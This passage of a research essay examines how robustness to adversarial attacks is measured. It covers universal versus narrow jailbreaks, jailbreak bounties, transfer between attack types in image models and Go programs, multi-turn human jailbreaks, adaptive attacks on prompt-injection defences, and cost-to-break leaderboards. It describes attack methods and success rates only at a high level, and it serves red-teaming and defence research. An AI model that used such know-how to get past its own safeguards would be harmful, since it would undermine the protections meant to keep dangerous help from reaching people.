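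The best reply is that an attacker needs several jailbreaks that work at the same time, while the company keeps blocking them. In one test, Anthropic trained a classifier on generated variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it in a product could take days. The company also has more chances to notice an attacker who tries many jailbreaks. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks.

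In the same test, however, retraining raised the share of a set of harmless advanced biology questions that the classifier blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company also can't repair a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and an attacker with several good ones has a strong reason not to reveal them.

Companies could measure this risk with data they already have. They could take all the narrow jailbreaks that worked on a given day and calculate the share of questions that at least one of them gets the model to answer. Ignoring narrow jailbreaks looks fairly safe if that share is 35%, but at 95% attackers have the equivalent of a universal jailbreak, and the official count of zero is misleading.

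### Who sets the bar

The company that wants to release a model usually chooses the questions, decides how detailed an answer must be and rules on whether a jailbreak is universal. Anthropic also interpreted its own ASL-3 standard, and acknowledged that others might read it as requiring more. It has an obvious interest in a definition under which its safeguards pass. As Anthropic describes it, the Fable incident would rank at or near the bottom of the draft severity scale.

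OpenAI's bounties are even harder for outsiders to judge. Applicants need OpenAI's approval, and the 2025 rules put all prompts, answers and findings under a confidentiality agreement. There are good reasons not to publish jailbreaks for biological weapons, but the agreement also stops participants from publicly disputing a ruling.

In its defence, Anthropic published the results of the public test, including the two successes that it could have left out of the universal count without comment. Governments and outside organisations also test its models before release. Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to models and safeguards, and wants all leading developers to follow the same rules. But outside testers can solve the problem only if they are free to choose their own questions and definition of success. A government agency that looks only for universal jailbreaks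 would miss the same attacks as the company. The research group FAR.AI avoids a yes-or-no definition by ranking safeguards by how much they cost to break.

### Testing whether universality tracks harm

The most direct test is to give people jailbreaks and measure how much they can do with them. Anthropic ran a small trial like this, described in the appendix to its ASL-3 report. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

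The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search, even though Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak got the model to answer, but the answers apparently weren't good enough to help. With only eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would help as little.

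Another comparison from the ASL-3 report is less convincing. Anthropic scored answers from the public test by how many important details they contained. The average scores of successful jailbreaks, added up over the eight questions, were about 69% of an unguarded model's. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they had no reason to improve it. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

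These results suggest that a model can answer a question without giving useful help, which supports Anthropic's emphasis on quality. They don't show that universal jailbreaks are more dangerous than a collection of narrow ones. Researchers could test this in a larger trial by adding one group with a universal jailbreak and another with several narrow ones to the groups with an unguarded model and with internet search. If only the universal jailbreak led to much better plans, the companies would have good grounds for their definition. If both jailbreak groups improved by about the same amount, the companies should stop treating narrow jailbreaks as minor.

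For hacking, the answer may come sooner from real incidents. Investigators could record how many answers an attacker got from a model, how many jailbreaks the attacker used, and whether a weaker model could have given the same help. If serious attacks often relied on one or two answers, universality would be a poor guide to which jailbreaks need an urgent response.

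## Does robustness to restricted attacks carry over to other attacks?

Supporters of training a model against small changes hope it will also do better against attacks it never saw in training, which researchers call robustness transfer. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and the answer matters because few people care about the norm ball for its own sake.

If small changes expose a general weakness, such as a reliance on patterns that people don't see, fixing that weakness should also help against rotated pictures and perhaps clever prompts. But a model might just learn to recognise the attack it trains on, as dmz suspected of Redwood's injury classifier. Its score on that attack would then rise while its scores on other attacks stayed the same or fell.

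### Early failures on images

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width. A slightly rotated cat is still a cat, but the rotation changes so many pixels that the new picture is usually far outside the norm ball. When they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each picture, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. They concluded that robustness to small pixel changes doesn't imply robustness to rotations.

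Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured how much robustness carries over between attacks on CIFAR-10. One attacker could change every pixel by up to 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Another could change any pixel by any amount, as long as the changes added up to no more than a fixed total. A third could rotate and shift the picture. The table gives each model's accuracy under attack:

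| Attack used in training | Limit on each pixel | Limit on the total change | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Limit on each pixel | 71.0% | about 19% | about 9% |
| Limit on the total change | 53.4% | 66.2% | not tested |
| Rotations and shifts | 0% | not tested | about 83% |

Training with a limit on the change to each pixel, the most common method, barely helped against rotations, and training on rotations didn't help at all against small pixel changes. Attacks that limit the total change across all pixels have more in common with per-pixel attacks than rotations do. Training with a limit on the total change gave most of the possible protection against per-pixel attacks, but the reverse gave much less.

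Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the same MNIST defence that Gilmer and colleagues later broke by changing the background. They tried to keep the total change to a picture small, rather than keeping each pixel's change within the defence's limit of 0.3. They designed their attacks using only three undefended models, yet 94.5% of the attacks fooled the defended one. The average total change was about the same as turning 34 of a picture's 784 pixels from black to white.

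They also tried training the model with a higher limit. With a limit of 0.3, it got 98.16% of ordinary digits and 91.14% of attacked ones right. At 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

### How a model can learn the limit

Tramèr and Boneh found out why a similar MNIST model had such narrow robustness. Most pixels in an MNIST picture are black (value 0), and the model had learned to filter out anything fainter than a certain brightness. An attacker who could add at most 0.3 to a black pixel therefore couldn't affect it. An attacker allowed to change fewer pixels by more could set some of them to 0.5, which was bright enough to get past the filter. Against attackers limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, the model's accuracy was only 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended model.

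This trick also made the model look more robust than it was. A small change from black did not affect the model's answer, so gradient-based attacks had no gradient to follow. Attacks that used only the model's answers broke it easily. Someone who tested the model only with gradient-based attacks could have wrongly concluded that it was robust to other attacks too.

### Training against several attacks at once

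Tramèr and Boneh use a simple artificial task to show why training on every attack one can think of may not be enough. A model has to predict whether a hidden answer is +1 or −1. Its input contains one strong clue that equals the answer 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues that each average 0.02 in the answer's direction, with random noise of about 1. The sum of the weak clues has the same sign as the answer about 98% of the time.

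An attacker who can change every clue by 0.04 can reverse the average of the weak clues but can't do much to the strong one. An attacker who can make changes totalling 2 can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1 but can barely move the sum of the weak clues, which is usually around 200. A model can therefore withstand the first attacker by using only the strong clue, or the second by using only the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no model can do better than chance on average across the two attacks.

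The trade-off was milder on real pictures, which are much more complicated. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on both small pixel changes and rotations got 65.7% of pictures right when the attacker could choose either attack. Without a trade-off, 71.0% would have been possible. On MNIST, a model trained on three kinds of pixel attack at once got only about 50% right, partly because it learned to mask its gradients.

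Training on two attacks also didn't fully protect a model against a mixture of them. When the attacker combined a weaker rotation with smaller pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A defender who lists every known attack may therefore still need to account for their combinations.

### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

These studies each covered only a few attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark to measure transfer more widely. They trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and defined an overall score from six attacks that defenders aren't supposed to use in training. One attack limits the total change to the pixels. The others warp the picture, alter it in the compressed form used by JPEG files, or add fog, snow or patterned noise. For each attack,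 a computer searches for the most damaging version instead of picking one at random.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the researchers compare each model with models trained on the attack in question. For an attack $A$ at six sizes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$, the score is

$$100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc is the model's accuracy under attack, and ATA is the best accuracy the researchers achieved by training on $A$ itself. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as if its designers had known the attack in advance. The range of sizes matters because one model seemed to withstand warping when the changes were small but failed when they were larger.

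The results for models trained with a limit on each pixel fit both predictions:

| Training limit, in brightness steps | Score on the attack used in training | Mean score on the six other attacks | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 79.8% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
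| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

Training against small changes also helped a lot against the other attacks when the limit on those changes was about 4 steps or less. With limits above 8 steps, the model improved further against the attack it was trained on but got worse against the rest. Anyone who looked only at the usual norm-ball score would have picked one of these worse models.

Training with a limit on straight-line distance did better, with a mean score of up to 50.7. An undefended model scores 14.0 and models trained on each specific attack score 100, so this closes about 43% of the gap. Scores improved on every attack except fog. Training against both kinds of small change took twice as much computation and raised the mean only to 50.9.

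OpenAI, where some of the researchers worked, concluded that robustness "does not transfer broadly to unforeseen distortions". That seems a little too negative, since the method raised the mean score from 14.0 to 50.7. But the choice of attack matters. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against warped images sometimes made models less robust to other changes.

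### Better models without adversarial training

A later version of the benchmark weakens the case for training on small changes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) expanded the collection to 19 attacks and used eight of them for the main score, which is now the average accuracy under attack. People correctly labeled 91.2% of the attacked pictures, compared with 95.4% of ordinary ones, so a model that saw as people do should score very well.

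| Model | Adversarial training | Ordinary pictures | Average over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Limit on each pixel | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Limit on straight-line distance | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 27.7% |

The three ResNet-50 models have the same design, so comparing them is the fairest test of transfer. Adversarial training helped, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at least 20 points. The two newer models scored higher without it and did much better on ordinary pictures, so a researcher who wants broad robustness has other options. The comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless, because the newer models are larger and benefited from years of other improvements in computer vision.

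DINOv2's score may be too high, though. Its accuracy was 15.3% under the standard search for small changes, but zero under a stronger search. The stronger search lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with a limit on each pixel only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The benchmark's eight attacks use the weaker kind of search, so they may miss many of DINOv2's mistakes.

Transfer was much larger on CIFAR-10, where training with a limit on each pixel raised the average from 7.4% to 39.8%. Adding PixMix, which alters training pictures without an attacker, also helped. A model scored 41.4% when trained on small changes alone, 15.0% with PixMix alone, and 47.4% with both. These gains suggest that models learn more than how to recognise the attack.

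However, all of these attacks distort a given picture, so the benchmark doesn't test whether this robustness would help against someone who takes a new photograph.

### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, an attacker has more freedom, but scoring is still simple. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player can capture a group of stones by surrounding it. An attacker may make any legal move, so the rules of the game limit the attacker instead of a norm ball. The rules also determine the winner, so nobody has to judge the result.

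*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and KataGo fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

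Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One came from KataGo's developer, who had already started some of the program's practice games from positions that contained the ring attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further against the retrained program, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This further training took only 8% as much computation as the defence, and the attacker's strategy hardly changed.

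The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. Each round produced a new attacker and then a program trained to beat it. The final program beat every attacker it had trained against, but new attackers could still beat it. Below, "positions searched" is a rough measure of how far ahead the defending program looks before each move. Searching 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | New attacker | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched |
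|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Uses a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Continues from the earlier attackers | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Trained without access to the earlier rounds | 81% | 512 |

The last attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used for the defence. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different kind, and ring attacks beat the new network too.

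Training made the program somewhat harder to beat, especially when it searched many positions. But people find the different rings about equally easy to defend against, because the same idea works for all of them. The program seems to have learned particular shapes rather than this general idea. The attackers generalised better, since each could usually also beat all the earlier versions of the program.

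This is strong evidence for the narrow prediction, but weaker support for the critics of restricted attackers. The attackers in these experiments could play any legal move, and training against them still gave narrow protection. Nearly all of them found some version of the same trick, so the program faced a narrow range of attacks in practice. Removing restrictions on attackers may not help much if their attacks are still so similar.

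### People who send several messages

For language models, the usual restricted attacker is a program that sends one message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences that mostly did well against such programs. All four started from the same small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal state when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT is latent adversarial training, and DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

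Experienced testers then tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages in that time. Up to three testers could try each request, with each starting from scratch.

| Defence | Requests on which any automatic attack succeeded | Requests on which people succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
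| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (developers' own test) | 70.4% |

Successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, and about 92% of them needed more than one message. The testers also adapted. For example, one tester who had often used a trick against CYGNET found that it almost never worked on LAT and switched to another that worked.

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the columns directly. People could send several messages and adjust how random the model's answers were, while the programs sent one message but sometimes had access to the model's weights. People also cost far more. A person's success had to satisfy more reviewers than a program's, so the success rates for people are probably a little low.

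A low score against automatic attacks didn't mean that a model was safe from people. But the scores were of some use, since RR, LAT and DERTA ranked in the same order against automatic attacks and against people. CYGNET was an exception, with the best score against automatic attacks but a worse result than RR against people.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the defences helped against people, because the testers didn't attack the original Llama 3. RR helped a lot if they would have succeeded on 95% of requests there, but did almost nothing if they would have succeeded on 55%. Li and colleagues also left out defences trained against one particular attack, so their results are mainly about whether automatic scores predict human success, and only indirectly about adversarial training. It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from using people and how much from allowing several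 messages. Limiting people to one message would help separate the two, as the researchers suggest.

### Training on one family of jailbreaks

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests transfer between kinds of jailbreak more directly. The defence adjusts a small number of a model's attention heads, which determine which earlier words affect the next one. The researchers normally train it on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and nonsense text optimised by computer to get past safeguards. They then trained separate versions, each on only one of these.

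The usual version rejected 96.58% of attacks on average. The version trained only on nonsense text rejected 97.18%, and the one trained only on human jailbreaks rejected 98.32%. All of them wrongly refused about 10% to 11% of the requests in a test for excessive caution, so the versions with narrower training didn't reject more attacks just by refusing far more requests in general.

The version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, also rejected 96.44%, so this result is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. The defence may work because it learns to recognise the harmful request inside a jailbreak, in which case training on restricted attacks added very little. High averages against known attacks also deserve some suspicion after what happened to RR, LAT and CYGNET.

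Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Training on altered embeddings made some models more robust to rewritten requests, but the "purple" models failed against a new search of the same kind. Robustness can transfer between attacks on language models, but it's hard to predict when it will.

### Methods that carried over

Methods from restricted research have carried over to other attacks better than the scores have. Adversarial training is the clearest example. Redwood used it on stories and Tseng and colleagues used it on Go, neither of which involved a norm ball. Engstrom and colleagues adapted it to rotations by trying ten random rotations of each picture and training on the worst. Combined with a vote over several slightly rotated copies of each picture, this raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures to 56%, from 34% for a model trained on random rotations.

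Adaptive evaluation carried over even better. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against each finished defence, as people who broke image defences had learned to do. If they had tested their programs only against the old attackers, they would have reported a success.

Gradient search, the field's main tool for finding attacks, has done less well. Engstrom and colleagues found that it often missed damaging rotations that simply trying many would find. In tests by Li and colleagues, people who couldn't see the models' weights did far better than an attack that used gradients to find nonsense text, which succeeded on only 2.9% of requests against both RR and LAT.

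Restricted research produced useful methods, such as adversarial training and adaptive evaluation, which is a good argument for having done some of it. But researchers can now use these methods without a norm ball, so the methods are a much weaker reason to keep raising scores on CIFAR-10.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No study so far has trained otherwise identical language models with and without restricted attacks and then let people attack them freely. Researchers could start from one open model and make four copies, using the same amount of computation and the same number of training examples for each:

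- The first trains only on plain harmful requests.
- The second also trains on one restricted attack, such as short nonsense text added to a request.
- The third also trains on varied jailbreaks written by people.
- The fourth also trains on harmless requests with random nonsense added, to show what unusual text does by itself.

The researchers would adjust the copies until each refused the same share of harmless requests. Testers who didn't know which copy they had would then try to get answers to randomly assigned harmful requests, using as many messages as they wanted. The main result would be the average time testers needed per success.

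If restricted attacks expose a general weakness, making the second copy more robust to nonsense text should also make it harder for people to break, so they should take much longer to break it than the first or fourth copy. If the second copy only learns the attack's style, it could score nearly 100% against nonsense text, but people could still break it as quickly as the first. The researchers could check for this directly by adding the optimised nonsense to harmless requests. A model that had learned the style would start refusing them.

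The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If successes arrive at random at a steady rate, about 33 per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the time needed per success. If each success takes half an hour, including failed attempts, that is about 17 hours per copy. Detecting a 25% increase would take about 315 successes, or 158 hours, per copy. Testers differ in skill, so the experiment would need more successes and hours than this unless each tester attacked all four copies.

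## Can defences be compared when attackers may send anything?

Researchers can restrict the attacker to a norm ball, run the same strong search on two image classifiers, and compare the scores. They have no similarly strong search for free text, where skilled people still find attacks that programs miss. When an attack on a language model fails, the model may have no weakness, or it may have one that would be exposed by an attack nobody thought to try.

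A long search that finds no successful attack doesn't show that none exists. If a team attacks a model for 300 hours without success, and its successes would come at random at a steady rate, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 100 hours. But this limit applies only to that team and its methods, and another team that knows a different trick might break the model in an afternoon.

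### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose that defence A has an obscure weakness, which gives any attacker a 5% chance of success in each hour. Defence B is confusing, so nothing works for the first ten hours, but an attacker who has figured it out has a 30% chance in each later hour. An expert who has beaten a similar defence can skip the first ten hours. The chances of a break are:

| Attacker | Defence A | Defence B |
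|---|---|---|
| Beginner with 10 hours | 40% | 0% |
| Beginner with 20 hours | 64% | 97% |
| Expert with 2 hours | 10% | 51% |

A company that hires beginners for 10 hours to test both defences will think B is perfect. If it pays for 20 hours or hires an expert, it will prefer A. Neither result is wrong, because B is better against people who give up quickly and A is better against someone planning a weapon.

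Rankings can also depend on the kind of attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. They gave each attack ten tries per harmful request:

| Attack | Success on the ordinary model | Success on the safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for nonsense text | 36% | 67% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 98% | 75% |
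| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |

Someone who ran only the gradient search would conclude that the safety training had backfired. But an attacker who used the best of the three attacks on each model would succeed 98% of the time on the ordinary model and 83% on the safety-trained one. The training therefore probably helped a little, though a fourth attack could change that conclusion.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

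Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems for language models are less well defined than earlier ones, and harder to solve and evaluate. An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but people disagree about which answers from a chatbot are harmful. Even a clearly harmful answer may not reveal a weakness. For example, a user who pastes in dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

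The language models that judge the answers can make this worse. Some of them count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless.

Rando and colleagues describe six areas of research where such problems have grown:

| Research area | What makes it hard now |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Researchers have no formal definition of harm and no natural limit on prompts |
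| Models that resist retraining for harmful uses | The attacker may change the model's weights as well as its input |
| Poisoned training data | Poison can enter at several stages, and one training run can cost millions of dollars |
| Prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads | A fair test needs a realistic software agent with working tools |
| Membership inference, or finding out whether a text was in the training data | Training texts overlap, so a model may know the plot of a book it never trained on |
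| Unlearning | Developers want to remove a whole subject, such as bioweapons, without harming knowledge of biology |

Unlearning shows the change most clearly. It originally meant removing the influence of one training example, and researchers found exact methods for that. Removing knowledge of a whole subject has no equally precise definition.

An obvious reply is that researchers have finally started on the real problem and should expect it to be messy. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real vulnerability is useful even without a precise definition of harm. But they recommend formal sub-problems for papers meant to advance scientific understanding, much as Schwinn and colleagues call for simpler objectives. Rando and colleagues also doubt that newer models' greater resistance to attacks is the right kind of progress, because a model can fail less often on average and still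 fail against the best attacker. A 2026 version of their paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

The best evidence for their worry about evaluation comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some gave the model extra instructions, some trained it on known attacks, some filtered its inputs, and some relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, still failed 71% of the time.

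These results don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences and chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each. They achieved their aim, which was to show that the original evaluations were too weak.

An attacker's knowledge can also change how two defences rank. On the model Llama-3.3 70B, a fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time against a defence called MELON and 33% against Google's Model Armor. An automatic search that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time against it, compared with 82% against Model Armor. With full knowledge of MELON, the search succeeded 95% of the time. With 80 test cases, the first two gaps between the defences could be due to chance, but the last, 95% against 82%, probably isn't.

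Another defence, Data Sentinel, behaved a little like defence B in the earlier example. The automatic attacker did badly at first, then found a few attacks that partly worked and improved quickly. A tester with a small budget might have stopped before this improvement.

The researchers also held a contest with over 500 human participants. Both people and the automatic search attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because many of them could try each combination and the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A good program may therefore already beat many individual human testers, though not a large group of them.

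### Hours, attempts and prizes

If every defence fails eventually, researchers can still measure how much effort each one takes to break. Computer security has long called this the *work factor*. Redwood measured minutes per failure, and the UK's AI Security Institute measures the time its testers need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, though every system tested remained vulnerable. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an improvement of this kind, from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. It also reports that times differ by subject, with 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

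The time to a single success is very noisy, however. If successes come at random at a steady rate, and a team times one success against each of two defences, one time must be about 39 times the other before chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten independent successes against each, a ratio of about 2.5 is enough. A 40-fold rise would therefore be only just convincing if it rested on one success per model. But testers presumably gain experience between models, which would shorten later times, so the true improvement could be larger. This seems like progress, even if a good enough attacker can still break every defence.

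Contests can collect many more successes. In November 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan ran one in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of these attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 messages for an even chance of breaking the hardest model and six for the easiest. But only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, so the average may reflect unsuccessful beginners more than the few people a company should worry about.

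Companies can also look at the price of a break. If someone claims a $25,000 bounty, a buyer can probably get a similar break for about that much. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because skilled people may have better-paid work. A tester with a 5% chance of winning $25,000 can expect $1,250 on average, which pays for about 12 hours at $100 an hour. Nobody won Anthropic's first bounty, but that result is more informative because participants spent thousands of hours on it.

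Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest counting the attacker's computation for automatic attacks. On one model, gradient search took about 20 times as much computation as templates to reach a 50% success rate. This difference disappears if researchers count only attempts. Counting computation leaves out the time people spent inventing the templates, which may be most of the effort.

Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should try to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers would spend, even if they can't prevent every attack. Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard, and wouldn't call a defence secure if an attacker could break it with a day on a computer cluster. For a chatbot that anyone can use, the first view seems more practical, because requiring more resources will stop some attackers. But once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort,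 so the difficulty of finding it no longer protects the model.

### What it costs to break four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI ranked four leading models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which an attacker can combine in over 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

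The researchers tested these combinations on requests for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests in each of these five domains. If it worked on at least half of the eight requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 more. If it passed again, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain and counted it as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

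| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is what the random search cost divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one:

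$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{attempts per combination}$$

This estimate counts ten variations of one trick as little more than a single weakness, and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The price depends heavily on the method. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok in hacking, while the more careful estimate is $206. The researchers found the same ranking of models under every method and setting they tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

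Fable and Sol "held" in the sense that none of the 1,500 combinations was universal in any domain. A combination that worked on 70% of requests wouldn't have counted. The $14,000 figure is a statistical minimum. If more than about 0.3% of all the combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly have included one. An attacker picking at random would therefore probably have to test over 330 combinations, and the researchers multiplied this number by the cost of each test. The result mostly depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. If it had tried ten times as many without success, the minimum would have been about ten times higher for the same models. The figure also can't be used to tell whether Fable or Sol is stronger.

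The automatic judge adds some uncertainty. When people checked 600 responses, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the harmful answers. If it misses harmful answers at that rate on every request, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests will score about 57%, and a jailbreak must work on about 98% to reach the required 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The judge could also have missed a jailbreak of Fable or Sol, but this seems less likely because people checked 100 responses from an earlier model by each of the same two companies and, after reviewing disputed cases, found no successful jailbreaks.

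The biggest limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. Its attacker is still restricted, though to a list of techniques instead of a norm ball, and this restriction is a large part of why the test is repeatable. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a similar benchmark, which compares a system's ordinary safety with its safety under attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests whether models still refuse when attacked with common techniques.

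By the subset argument, a model that passes any of these tests may still fail against an attack the test left out. FAR.AI acknowledges this and calls its standard a minimum. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed, so a good score against fixed attacks alone is not enough to rely on. The evidence for Fable is stronger on hacking, where people had already spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards with whatever methods they chose.

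### Objections and replies

Critics can object that all these results depend on who attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants succeeded in 9.3% of their attempts on an unprotected version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 23.8% on the same task with a filter called PromptGuard. These success rates are a poor measure of the defence, because the filter probably didn't make the model more vulnerable. Better attackers may have tried the protected version, or people may have kept sending an attack that already worked.

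One way to compare defences is to have the same people attack every model without knowing which is which, and Gray Swan keeps its models anonymous. This helps within one contest, but the next one will have different people with newer tricks. FAR.AI offers evidence that different attackers can produce similar rankings. Its expert found far more jailbreaks than random search did, but both had the most success with nearly the same models and domains, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.93. This is reassuring, but it covers only Grok and Gemini, and both searches used the same 67 techniques.

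Another objection is that the models keep changing. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update them without saying so, so if an attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw or the original claim was wrong. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out, which keeps its ranking current but doesn't let anyone repeat an old result. Testers also have less time with new models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some say they now get days instead of weeks before a release, so a model may pass partly because the test was short.

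Testers also keep some of their work private. FAR.AI removed details of its successful attacks from the public report, and Gray Swan withholds its benchmark questions so that they don't end up in training data. Both have good reasons, but outsiders then have to trust them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, add that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, so some known weaknesses may never reach the people who run these tests. Secrecy seems the easiest objection to answer, because FAR.AI offers its full report to governments, developers and established security researchers, and a second team could use it to repeat the test without publishing anything dangerous.

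### What a repeatable test would need

When attackers may send anything, a repeatable test has to repeat the conditions rather than the attacks. An independent organisation could keep a fixed copy of each system, including its filters, so that later teams attack the same thing. The test would also need a fixed set of requests and an agreed definition of success, with people checking a sample of the judge's decisions. A common severity scale for jailbreaks would help, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed one, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

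The organisers should assign teams to defences at random, tell them how each defence works and give them all the same budget. Some teams should attack an undefended copy, to show how much protection the defence adds. Others could attack a copy with a planted weakness, like the hidden key that Schwinn and colleagues suggest, to check how good the teams are. The organisers should report the share of teams that had succeeded after 1 hour, 10 hours, 100 hours and so on, separately for beginners and experts, so that readers can see where a ranking reverses.

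Each new round should also include an old defence. If the new teams break it in half the time earlier teams needed, attackers have probably improved, and the organisers can allow for this when judging the new defences.

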